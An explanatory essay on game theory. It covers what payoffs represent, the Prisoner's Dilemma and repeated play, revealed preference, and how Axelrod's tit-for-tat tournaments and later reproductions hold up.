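# When game theory misleads about real behaviour and when it helps

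## What a game model assumes and what its payoffs stand for

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what other people choose, such as wage bargaining, elections, arms races and chess. In a formal game, each player has a set of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for every point at which the player might have to choose. Each combination of strategies gives each player a payoff, a number that represents how much that player values the result. The theorist then applies a solution concept, a rule for picking out the combinations of strategies that rational players might arrive at.

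The rest is deduction, and other people can check a deduction. The payoffs are harder to check, because nobody can look at one.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied a game of this kind at the RAND Corporation, where mathematicians worked on military strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other robber) and confessing as defecting. In the commonest numerical version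 the payoffs are these, with Row's number first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are called the temptation (T = 5), the reward (R = 3), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same dilemma in a single round.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for a player whatever the others do. Column faces the same payoffs. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

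Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who defects alone raises their payoff from 3 to 5.

For this argument to work, each player needs to know only her own payoffs, and she need not guess what the other will do. Most games require stronger assumptions. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match, the other if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the loser always wants to switch. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which are plans to choose at random with fixed probabilities. In this equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. Other games have several equilibria,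 and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* observes that the equilibrium concept then loses much of its appeal, since something outside the matrix has to lead the players to expect the same one.

### When repetition makes cooperation possible

The case for defecting weakens if the same two players may meet again and can react to what happened before. The continuation weight, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. It can represent either the probability of a next round or a discount on later rewards, and the mathematics is the same. Suppose both players adopt the harshest available threat, known as the grim trigger, in which they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever.

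Against such a partner, a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 5 once, and 1 in every round after that:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. In letters:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a player gains by cheating once, and the bottom is that gain plus the loss from one round of punishment. The threat is also credible, because once punishment has started, defecting is the best reply to a partner who will never cooperate again. A weight of one half is not very demanding, since if δ is the chance of another round, the pair expects to play only two rounds on average. At δ = 0.9, cooperating yields 30 and cheating yields 14.

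In theory, this cooperation breaks down if both players know which round is last. Both defect in that round because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of their report that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also described the grim trigger and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

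Constant defection by both players is an equilibrium at every value of δ, and the folk theorem shows that patient players can also sustain almost any intermediate amount of cooperation. So the condition δ ≥ 1/2 means only that cooperation *can* last. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as players gained experience. Their survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), confirms that cooperation is more likely where an equilibrium can support it. But *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with robot opponents, notes that in earlier work a significant share of players always defected even when the condition held.

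Some people also cooperate when there is only one round. The theory predicts that no one will, so either these people are making a mistake or the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not measure what they care about.

### Two readings of a payoff

On the first reading, a payoff is a material reward, such as money, points or years out of prison. The player's objective function, meaning what she is trying to maximise, is then her own total. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, gives examples where something like this is plausible, such as a football team that wants to outscore its opponents or a company that seeks profit. The main advantage of this reading is that an experimenter can set the payoffs by handing out cash. But it can be false, because people may care about their partner or about keeping a promise. Bargaining experiments have measured how much money some people give up for fairness.

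On the second reading, a payoff covers everything that motivates the player, including guilt, loyalty and spite. The theory then requires only consistent preferences, as Gintis (2005) stresses, and not selfishness, since those preferences may take other people's payoffs into account. So "she cooperated because she felt sorry for him" is no objection to the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player with that motive was playing a different game. The drawback of this reading is that nobody knows which game people are playing until somebody has seen them choose, and by then the payoffs may only restate the choice.

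Rubinstein (2001), in *A theorist's view of experiments*, argues that a strategic game changes entirely when its payoffs stand for money or evolutionary fitness instead of utilities, even though the formal model is identical. An assumption that is plausible for one kind of payoff may be absurd for another.

### How much a small error about motives can matter

None of this would be very worrying if small mistakes about motives led to small mistakes about behaviour. A worked example shows that they need not. Keep the 5, 3, 1 and 0 as points, and let each player value her own points plus *a* times the other player's points. At a = 0 she is selfish, and at a = 1 she counts both players equally. Her four payoffs become:

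| What happens | Her payoff | a = 0.2 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 + 3a | 3.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| She defects, the other cooperates | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| She cooperates, the other defects | 5a | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Both defect | 1 + a | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Defecting is better against a cooperator when 5 > 3 + 3a, which means a < 2/3, and better against a defector when 1 + a > 5a, which means a < 1/4. These two thresholds divide the values of a into three ranges, each of which gives a different game.

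When a is below 1/4, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. When a is above 2/3, cooperation is dominant, so the dilemma is gone. Between these values, each player wants to do the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other, neither wants to be the one who swerves, and the worst result is that neither does. The game then has three equilibria: one in which only Row cooperates, one in which only Column does, and a mixed one in which each cooperates with probability (4a − 1)/(1 + a). That probability is about 15% at a = 0.3 and two thirds at a = 0.5.

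So a modeller who puts the weight at 0.2 when it is really 0.3 has the wrong kind of game and wrongly predicts that both players will certainly defect. Putting it at 0 when it is really 0.2 is twice as large an error, yet the prediction for a single round is still exactly right. Payoffs need to be more accurate the nearer they lie to a threshold, and judging how near they are requires a rough idea of the payoffs. Predictions become more sensitive to the weight when the game is repeated. With the new payoffs, the grim trigger sustains cooperation when δ ≥ (2 − 3a)/(4 − a), and that requirement falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as *a* rises from 0 to 1/4. Using 0 instead of 0.2 therefore matters for any pair whose δ lies between the requirements for those two weights.

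The example also assumes that both players have the same weight and know it. If a selfish player faces one whose weight is 0.5, he still defects, because defecting is dominant for him. Her best response is to cooperate, which gives her a payoff of 2.5 instead of 1.5. She ends up with no points, so an observer who reads payoffs as points would say she had made a mistake.

### Can choices supply the payoffs?

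One remedy is to infer payoffs from people's choices instead of guessing at their motives. Economists call this revealed preference. They developed it for consumers, whose purchases at different prices show how they rank goods. The economist Ken Binmore has argued for using it in game theory, and Lehtinen (2011) examines the case for doing so in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*.

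Binmore derives Adam's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the choices Adam would make. If Adam would defect knowing that Eve was going to cooperate, Binmore assigns a larger number to defecting against a cooperator than to cooperating with one. He sets the other two payoffs in the same way, from what Adam would do if he knew that Eve was going to defect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma Adam would defect in both cases, so if he is consistent he will defect whatever he guesses about Eve. If he cooperates, the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. The higher payoff only means that Adam would choose to defect, so Binmore considers it nonsense to say that he defects *because* the payoff is higher.

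Lehtinen accepts much of this, including that all the motives belong in the payoffs and that an analyst who has fixed the payoffs should not change them partway through. But the choices people make *in* a game cannot define the payoffs *of* that game, because a game never offers them a choice among all its outcomes. Suppose player 1 goes left or right. After left, player 2 chooses between outcome A, worth 2 to player 1 and 4 to player 2, and outcome D, worth 0 and 3. After right, player 2 chooses between B, worth 3 and 2, and C, also worth 0 and 3. Player 1 likes B best, but she goes left because she can see that after right player 2 would pick C. Player 2 then picks A, and anyone who inferred from player 1's move that she prefers A to B would be wrong.

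The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives an example in which even a separate experiment would not reveal a player's preferences. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and Elizabeth decides whether to accept. An experimenter cannot offer Darcy a choice between acceptance and refusal to find out which he prefers, because that choice is Elizabeth's.

A hypothetical version survives, in which a payoff records what a player *would* choose if someone offered her the outcomes directly. Lehtinen finds this acceptable as a definition. It is much weaker as a way of finding anything out, because the modeller has to know how the player sees the outcomes. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a person takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the apple when it is the last one. The choices look inconsistent. Binmore replies that taking the last apple is a different outcome because it is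 rude, and that the inconsistency disappears once the modeller describes the outcomes properly. This works only if the modeller already knows that taking the last apple is rude. If modellers may also redescribe outcomes whenever choices look inconsistent, no choice can ever count as inconsistent.

Binmore sees the danger, at least for backward induction, which he says is compatible with any behaviour in a finite game with fully visible moves if the theorist may fill in the payoffs afterwards. His safeguard is to ask whether payoffs fitted to behaviour in one situation also predict behaviour in others. Someone who explains cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma by fitting a concern for others should be able to predict what the same people do next, and Binmore objects that they change their behaviour markedly as they gain experience. Lehtinen takes no side on whether this defeats the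 explanation, but agrees that any sensible scientist should want results that carry over to new circumstances. That demand is the best protection the second reading has, because payoffs estimated in one situation and then held fixed in another can produce wrong predictions.

Payoffs may also be unable to represent some motives. Whether an act was kind depends on what the other person could have done instead, so a player who repays kindness values the same outcome differently depending on how it came about. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that the standard construction of utilities rules this out, because it requires that any consequence can be paired with any state of the world. If he is right, payoffs cannot include everything that matters to a player who reciprocates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that game theory would then make a testable claim after all, that reciprocity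 does not exist, and that the evidence seems to be against it.

### The story that goes with the matrix

If choices alone cannot supply the payoffs, something else has to connect the numbers to a situation. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008), in *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, argue that a story does this. A matrix becomes a model only when it is combined with an account of who the players are, what they can do and what they want.

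Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer's best illustration is the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau. A hunting party needs everyone at his post to catch a deer, but any hunter who sees a hare within reach will run after it. A standard textbook turns this into a game by "filling in a few details". Two hunters now decide simultaneously what to hunt. A stag is worth 4, which they share equally, and a hare is worth 1. Each therefore gets 2 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter gets 1 either way, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. They point out that these are more than details. The textbook version leaves out the size of the party, any chance to watch the others, ethics, reputation and the prospect of another hunt next week, in which the group might punish a deserter. Each omission may be reasonable, but the reasons for it lie in the story of the hunt.

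The story also affects which solution concept to apply. Reinhard Selten, a game theorist, imagined a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another in a series of towns. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market does. Backward induction therefore implies that the chain should never fight, not even against the first entrant. Selten accepted the logic but said he would still fight early entrants to deter later ones, and that he had met nobody who would do otherwise. The two views share the same game tree but rest on different judgements about how competitors would react to a chain with a record of price wars, and the tree contains no information about that.

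### Predicting, explaining and advising

People use game models to predict what players will do, to explain what players have done, and to advise a player on what to do. To make a prediction, the modeller must specify the payoffs before anyone has moved. An explanation is easier to produce because it can come afterwards, but it is worth less if the modeller chose the payoffs to fit what happened. Payoffs are easier to specify for advice, because the person who wants it can say what she values. But good advice also depends on what the other players will do. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply if the others play their equilibrium strategies. If they do not, another strategy may do better.

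Rubinstein rejects using game theory to predict behaviour and doubts its use for giving advice. *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein 1991) describes the subject as an abstract inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not an attempt to predict behaviour. On this view, a good model matches the situation as the participants perceive it, which may differ from how it physically is. Ten years later he called it "hopeless and, more importantly, pointless" to test the predictions of economic theory. He argued that experiments should check whether people find the considerations in a model natural. As for advice, he had yet to see a model contribute an insight that clearly should have influenced the real world. He even suspected that a course in game theory made students reason worse, though the results were inconclusive when he tested this in Tel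 Aviv.

His position has since moved further from testing. Rubinstein (2026), in *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist*, treats models as stories that need no predictive power and that readers should judge by their originality, beauty and relevance. He also concedes that his earlier defence, that models clarify concepts, fits classical work on subjects such as repeated interaction but not much of current theory.

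Hausman, by contrast, holds that game theory is committed to testable claims about people's rationality, preferences and beliefs. Binmore, who runs experiments himself, sees no need for theorists to avoid experimenters' scrutiny by saying that their theorems have no relevance to real people. Rubinstein also wants experiments and disagrees mainly about what they should test, so the two sides are closer than they sound. Rubinstein's view is a coherent account of what many theorists do, but people who use a model to forecast or recommend a choice can't appeal to it, because they are relying on a claim about behaviour that can be wrong.

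Game models are still difficult to test in practice. Lehtinen notes that when people do not play as a model predicts, the payoffs, the solution concept or the assumption that the players were rational may be wrong, and the failure alone does not show which. An experimenter could narrow this down by measuring the players' preferences before they play. But the economist Jörgen Weibull observed in 2002 that experimenters usually take great care over the rules of the game and simply assume the preferences.

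## Axelrod's tournaments and the case for tit-for-tat

The folk theorem is little help to someone playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because it allows almost any amount of cooperation, and the best way to play depends on what the other player does. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to find good strategies by asking researchers who had published on the game to write computer programs for it, and had the programs play one another. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) offered the results as a "primer" on how to play well.

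### The two tournaments

Axelrod received fourteen programs from psychologists, economists, mathematicians and other academics. He added a fifteenth, called RANDOM, that cooperated with probability one half. Every program played all the others and a copy of itself, in matches of 200 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Entrants knew in advance how long each match would be and that total points would decide the ranking. Two programs would score 600 each in a match if both always cooperated, and 200 each if both always defected.

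The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won with an average of 504 points per match. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport, who had studied the rule in the 1960s, submitted it. A much longer program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500 points, and RANDOM came last with 276.

Axelrod then invited new entries and published a detailed analysis of the first results for entrants to draw on. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that he received 62 entries, from people ranging from professors to a ten-year-old computer hobbyist. He also stopped telling entrants how long a match would last, so that nobody could plan to defect at the end. Each pair played five matches of between 63 and 308 rounds, averaging 151. Anyone could have entered tit-for-tat, but only Rapoport did,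 and it won again, narrowly. It averaged 434.7 points per match and the runner-up 433.9, while full cooperation would have earned 453.

### Axelrod's explanation

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is "nice", by which he meant that it is never the first to defect. It retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again, and is clear enough for a partner to work out.

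Nice programs did better than the others in both tournaments. In the first, the top eight programs were all nice, at least until the last few rounds, and none of the other seven were. In the second, 14 of the top 15 were nice, compared with only one of the bottom 15. Nice programs earned 600 points or nearly that when they played each other, and there were enough of them for these scores to raise their averages.

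Retaliation mattered because some programs tested whether they could exploit their partners. After the first tournament, Axelrod worked out that a more forgiving rule, tit for two tats, would have won it. This rule defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th. That tournament also included a program called Tester, which defected in the first round to check whether its partner would retaliate. If the partner did, Tester cooperated once and then played tit-for-tat. If not, Tester soon began defecting every other round. Tit for two tats never punished Tester, because Tester never defected twice in a row against it. Axelrod acknowledged that the right amount of forgiveness depends on which other programs are playing.

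Clarity should help because a partner who recognises tit-for-tat has good reason to cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight on the next round. The most tempting alternative is to defect and cooperate by turns, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on:

5 + 5δ² + 5δ⁴ + … = 5/(1 − δ²)

Cooperation with tit-for-tat is at least as good when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. The grim trigger needs only δ ≥ 1/2, because it never cooperates again after a defection. In the second tournament, the announced chance that any round would be the last was 0.00346, which makes δ about 0.997, so a program that could identify either strategy should have cooperated with it.

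Axelrod also tested how far the result depended on which programs entered. He made six altered versions of the second tournament, each giving much more weight to certain kinds of opponent, and tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other. He then simulated a thousand generations in which successful programs became more common, and tit-for-tat led throughout. From these results he advised players not to envy the other player's success, not to defect first, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever. He applied these lessons to business, legislatures, relations between states and the informal truces in the trenches of the First World War.

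### How a program can lead the table without winning a match

Tit-for-tat won both tournaments without ever beating anyone. A short run of moves against a partner who defects twice shows why it cannot (C is cooperate, D is defect):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | C | D | D | C | C | |
| Tit-for-tat's move | C | C | C | D | D | C | |
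| Partner's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The gap between the two scores changes only in a round where one player defects and the other cooperates, and then by 5 points. Tit-for-tat defects only in the round after its partner has defected, so it never defects more often than its partner. If the partner defects in the last round, tit-for-tat cannot respond and finishes 5 points behind. Otherwise the scores are level. If the match above had stopped after round 4, the partner would have led by 12 to 7.

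That is a poor record for a head-to-head contest, but total points don't measure matches won. For example, a small league might have ten rounds per match and four programs: tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a program that always defects, and a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round and then copies its partner.

| Points scored against: | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always defect | Total | Matches won |
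|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | – | 30 | 25 | 9 | 64 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | – | 13 | 9 | 52 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 25 | 13 | – | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| Always defect | 14 | 14 | 10 | – | 38 | 2 |

The program that always defects is the only one to win a match, but it comes last. It scores 5 points once against each opponent it exploits, then 1 point a round. Tit-for-tat draws or narrowly loses every match, but it draws the high-scoring ones.

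### One mistaken move

Both tournaments assumed that programs carried out every move as intended. In real dealings people slip, or misread what the other side did. Suppose that two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them defects by accident in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| Second player | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

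The second player copies the mistake in round 4, the first copies that defection in round 5, and they keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Until then, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If the next mistake is to cooperate when tit-for-tat calls for defection, both go back to cooperating. If a player instead defects by mistake, both then defect every round and get 1 point each.

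When two tit-for-tat players make mistakes with the same small probability, each of the four combinations of moves occurs in a quarter of rounds in the long run. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer only delays this. At an error rate of 1% per move, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

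Several variants of tit-for-tat deal with the problem. Tit for two tats ignores a single defection. Generous tit-for-tat forgives defections at random, about a third of the time in one common version, so a feud soon ends. Another rule, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, get 1 point each, and return to cooperation. But against a constant defector, a player using this rule cooperates every second round and is exploited each time.

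### Scoring the first tournament differently

Tit-for-tat's victories also depended on choices that Axelrod made when he designed the contest. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reworked the published scores of the first tournament to see how much the format, the objective and the payoffs mattered. (Amnon Rapoport, the lead author, is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat. He had co-written the program that came sixth.)

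They first examined the format by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five and sending each group's winner to a final, for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and Stein and Rapoport's, which had come sixth in the original tournament, won 24.8%. When the eight nice programs played only each other, Stein and Rapoport's came first and tit-for-tat tied for last.

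These percentages make tit-for-tat look further behind than it was. The two programs that overtook it each scored 600 against it, while it scored 595. Those are the scores that result if a program cooperates for 198 rounds and defects in the last two. When all the programs in a final mostly cooperate with each other, a few points from the closing rounds can decide the winner. In one final that Rapoport and colleagues describe, tit-for-tat finished within a single point of the winner, out of about 1,800. The advantage also depends on knowing when the match will end, and Axelrod withheld that information in the second tournament. So the exercise shows that first place was fragile, but it is weak evidence that the other two programs were better strategies.

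Their point about "kingmakers", a term Axelrod himself used, is more damaging. The nice programs all did about equally well against each other, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other programs, mainly the two that finished ninth and tenth. One of these, by Leslie Downing, estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after each of its own moves, then chose the moves with the highest expected score. Its initial estimates treated partners as unresponsive to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat retaliated promptly, which led the program to estimate that defecting would lower its score, and tit-for-tat scored 597 points against it. Most other nice programs reacted in ways that led it to the opposite estimate, and they scored between 158 and 309.

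The other kingmaker, by James Graaskamp, decided first place. Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against it, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored only 310. Tit-for-tat's total for the tournament was 61 points higher than their program's, so without Graaskamp's program it would have come second, 226 points behind.

The ranking also depends on the objective function. Ranked by matches won, as in football leagues and chess tournaments, tit-for-tat came last because it won none. Scott Feld's program, eleventh by points, came first with 12 wins. Across all 15 programs, the correlation between the rankings by wins and by points was about −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs it was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

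Rapoport and colleagues treat matches won as an equally reasonable objective. Whether it is depends on the situation, because changing the objective changes the game. If a player cares only about the difference between the two scores, defecting against a cooperator is worth +5, cooperating against a defector is worth −5, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0. Defection is still dominant, but the players no longer lose anything by both defecting, so there is no dilemma. Someone running for office or fighting for market share may care only about that difference, but total points are the better guide for a firm that wants reliable deliveries from a supplier.

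The payoff values matter as well. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had people play seven versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs, and the rate of cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%. It was lowest in a version where a lone defector gained 50 and the other player lost 50, while mutual cooperation brought each player only 1 and mutual defection −1. Here the grim trigger sustains cooperation only if δ is at least 49/51, or about 0.96, so players must expect more than 25 rounds, instead of two, for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit-for-tat would not win a tournament with still more extreme payoffs. They did not run one, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

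### Running the programs again

The first tournament cannot be repeated exactly, because the code has not survived. *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on the mathematics blog Un peu de math, describes an attempt to rebuild the programs from Axelrod's written descriptions. Across 500 repetitions, the political scientist Bernard Grofman's program came first and tit-for-tat eighth, although the top eight were close. Some of the descriptions are vague, so the rebuilt programs may differ from the originals. Without the code, nobody can tell whether that explains the different result or whether Axelrod ran too few repetitions to average out luck.

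The original programs for the second tournament do survive, in the old programming language Fortran. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them to run on modern machines and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Some programs make random choices, so the result varies from run to run. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs and had the highest average score, 2.88 points a round. Most other programs finished within a few places of their original positions. The main exception was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. Its original code contained a bug that may have affected the published result, and Knight and colleagues used a corrected version.

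A program called k42r, written by Otto Borufsen of Norway, won most of the remaining runs, about 31%. It had come third in 1980, but with different random numbers it might have won and become famous instead of tit-for-tat. It is a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat, with 77 program statements compared with tit-for-tat's five. In its normal state it mostly copies its partner, but it can also break out of alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the partner has cooperated, and if the partner seems to be playing at random or defects most of the time, k42r switches to defecting.

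The last feature makes sense against an opponent like RANDOM, whose moves do not depend on the other player's. Constant defection earns an average of 3 points a round against it, while tit-for-tat earns only 2.25. The features that end feuds were worth less in 1980 because few feuds started. Programs in the second tournament cooperated in 75% of all moves, and many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit-for-tat after reading that it had won the first tournament.

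Knight and colleagues then took 209 other strategies from a public software library and added every possible set of one, two, three or four of them to the original entries, which made almost 79 million tournaments. With the original entries still making up most of its opponents, tit-for-tat usually won: 85% of the time with one added strategy, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. When it lost, the winner was nearly always another of the original programs, usually k42r.

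When each move had a 1% chance of coming out wrong, cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, programs from the middle of the table rose to the top, and tit-for-tat dropped below k42r, which came only tenth. Knight and colleagues point out that this test is slightly unfair, since entrants would have prepared for errors if they had known about them. The finding is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the 1980 result outside a computer, where errors are normal.

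Tit-for-tat also lost its lead when all 209 newcomers joined at once, making a field of 272. The best of the 1980 programs was then k42r, in 16th place. Eleven of the top 15 were strategies produced by a computer through trial and error. The hand-written ones included Omega tit-for-tat, in third place, which copies its partner but also checks for deadlocks, and Gradual, which punishes each new defection for longer than the last and then cooperates for two rounds. When Knight and colleagues added errors to this large field, the best of the 1980 programs rose to fifth place at an error rate of 1% and third at 5%. Some entrants had apparently built in safeguards that they had no occasion to use in the original contest.

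### Strategies that computers found

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) explain where most of those computer-made strategies came from. They started with general templates, such as a table that lists a move for every recent history, and filled them in at random. In a typical run, they tested 40 versions against a large collection of known strategies, kept the ten with the highest total points, altered and recombined them, and repeated this for 500 generations.

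In a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, trained strategies took the top 11 places. The top strategy chooses each move from a 64-entry table, based on its partner's first two moves and both players' last two. It averaged 2.96 points a round. Tit-for-tat never won the tournament, and it cannot outscore its partner in a match.

The training collection overlapped heavily with the tournament field, so the winners had in effect been trained against many of their opponents. Although the training procedure optimised only for points, none of the top performers defected first. They cooperated fully with other strong strategies, punished defection quickly, and took advantage of weak opponents that tried to defect.

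The two objectives came apart here even more sharply than in 1979. Constant defection won about 162 of its 175 matches, and none of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 strategies with the most wins. Close behind constant defection came several zero-determinant strategies, a family that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. A player of this kind looks only at the previous round and chooses its probabilities of cooperating so as to force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run average scores. In the extortionate version, with the usual payoffs, the relationship is

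own score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

where χ is greater than 1. If χ is 2, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is twice the partner's, whatever the partner does. The partner does best by cooperating fully, but the extortioner gains even more. Tit-for-tat is the case χ = 1, which forces equal scores.

An extortionate strategy can outscore an individual opponent, but it does badly against another extortioner. Each tries to hold the other to the smaller share, and the only scores that satisfy both equations are 1 and 1. In the combined field that Knight and colleagues made from the 1980 entries and a 2012 tournament, the rankings of zero-determinant strategies varied widely. A generous version, which accepts a lower score than its partner when cooperation falls short, came first, ahead of k42r.

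Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) report the widest survey so far in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They ran 45,600 tournaments, each with between 3 and 195 randomly chosen strategies, and varied the length of the matches. Each set of strategies played four kinds of tournament: a standard one, one with errors, one with matches that ended at random, and one with both. The main results exclude tournaments with error rates or ending probabilities above 10%, which leaves between about 100 and 1,200 of each non-standard kind.

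No strategy did well in all four types of tournament. Trained strategies filled most of the top places in standard tournaments. In tournaments with errors, the best was Desired Belief Strategy, a hand-written program that models its partner's behaviour and can treat an odd move as an accident. In tournaments with both errors and random endings, neither trained nor hand-written strategies led, and more aggressive strategies did well.

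Glynatsi and colleagues revise Axelrod's advice based on how the winners behaved. Niceness helps in long matches and where there are no errors. A player should retaliate readily when matches are short and be generous when errors occur. It also helps to be clever and "a little bit envious", meaning willing to take advantage of weak partners. A player should adapt to the surroundings, since in most kinds of tournament the winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant. This might explain tit-for-tat's early success, because a program that copies its partners cooperates about as much as they do.

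The advice on generosity has the weakest support. Winners tended to cooperate about half the time after a partner had exploited them, which suggests some forgiveness. But in statistical models covering all entrants, forgiving a defection was associated with a worse rank in every kind of tournament, including those with errors. Both findings are correlations, and the sample includes only strategies that researchers happened to write.

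### What survives of Axelrod's conclusions

Writers have cited these tournaments as evidence that tit-for-tat is the best strategy, that simple strategies are best, and that reciprocity is a robust principle. These claims are easy to confuse because tit-for-tat is both simple and reciprocal.

Tit-for-tat is not the best strategy in general, and Axelrod did not quite claim that it was. He noted that no rule is best regardless of its opponents, and he listed three that would have won his first tournament. But he did think tit-for-tat unusually robust, and the economist Ken Binmore severely criticises this view in his review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*. In Axelrod's simulated evolution, tit-for-tat was the most common survivor, but it made up only a little more than a sixth of the final population. Axelrod had tried six starting mixtures of strategies. When the economist Bruce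 Linster explored the possible starting mixtures systematically, tit-for-tat ended up as the most common strategy only about a quarter of the time. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that tit-for-tat is very hard to beat on points when most opponents are willing to cooperate, quick to retaliate and free from error.

The evidence for simple strategies is weaker than tit-for-tat's victories suggest. In the second tournament, short programs did about as well on average as long ones. Complicated strategies have since done better in larger fields, particularly where there are errors to interpret or weak opponents to exploit. But a simple strategy can still come close to the best. One that Harper and colleagues trained remembers only the previous round and consists of four probabilities. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates 52% of the time after being exploited and 12%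 of the time after mutual defection, and never cooperates after exploiting its partner. It came tenth out of 176 and scored 98% as many points as the leader. The rule is simple to use, but finding it took a computer search against a known field, which a person facing unknown opponents cannot run.

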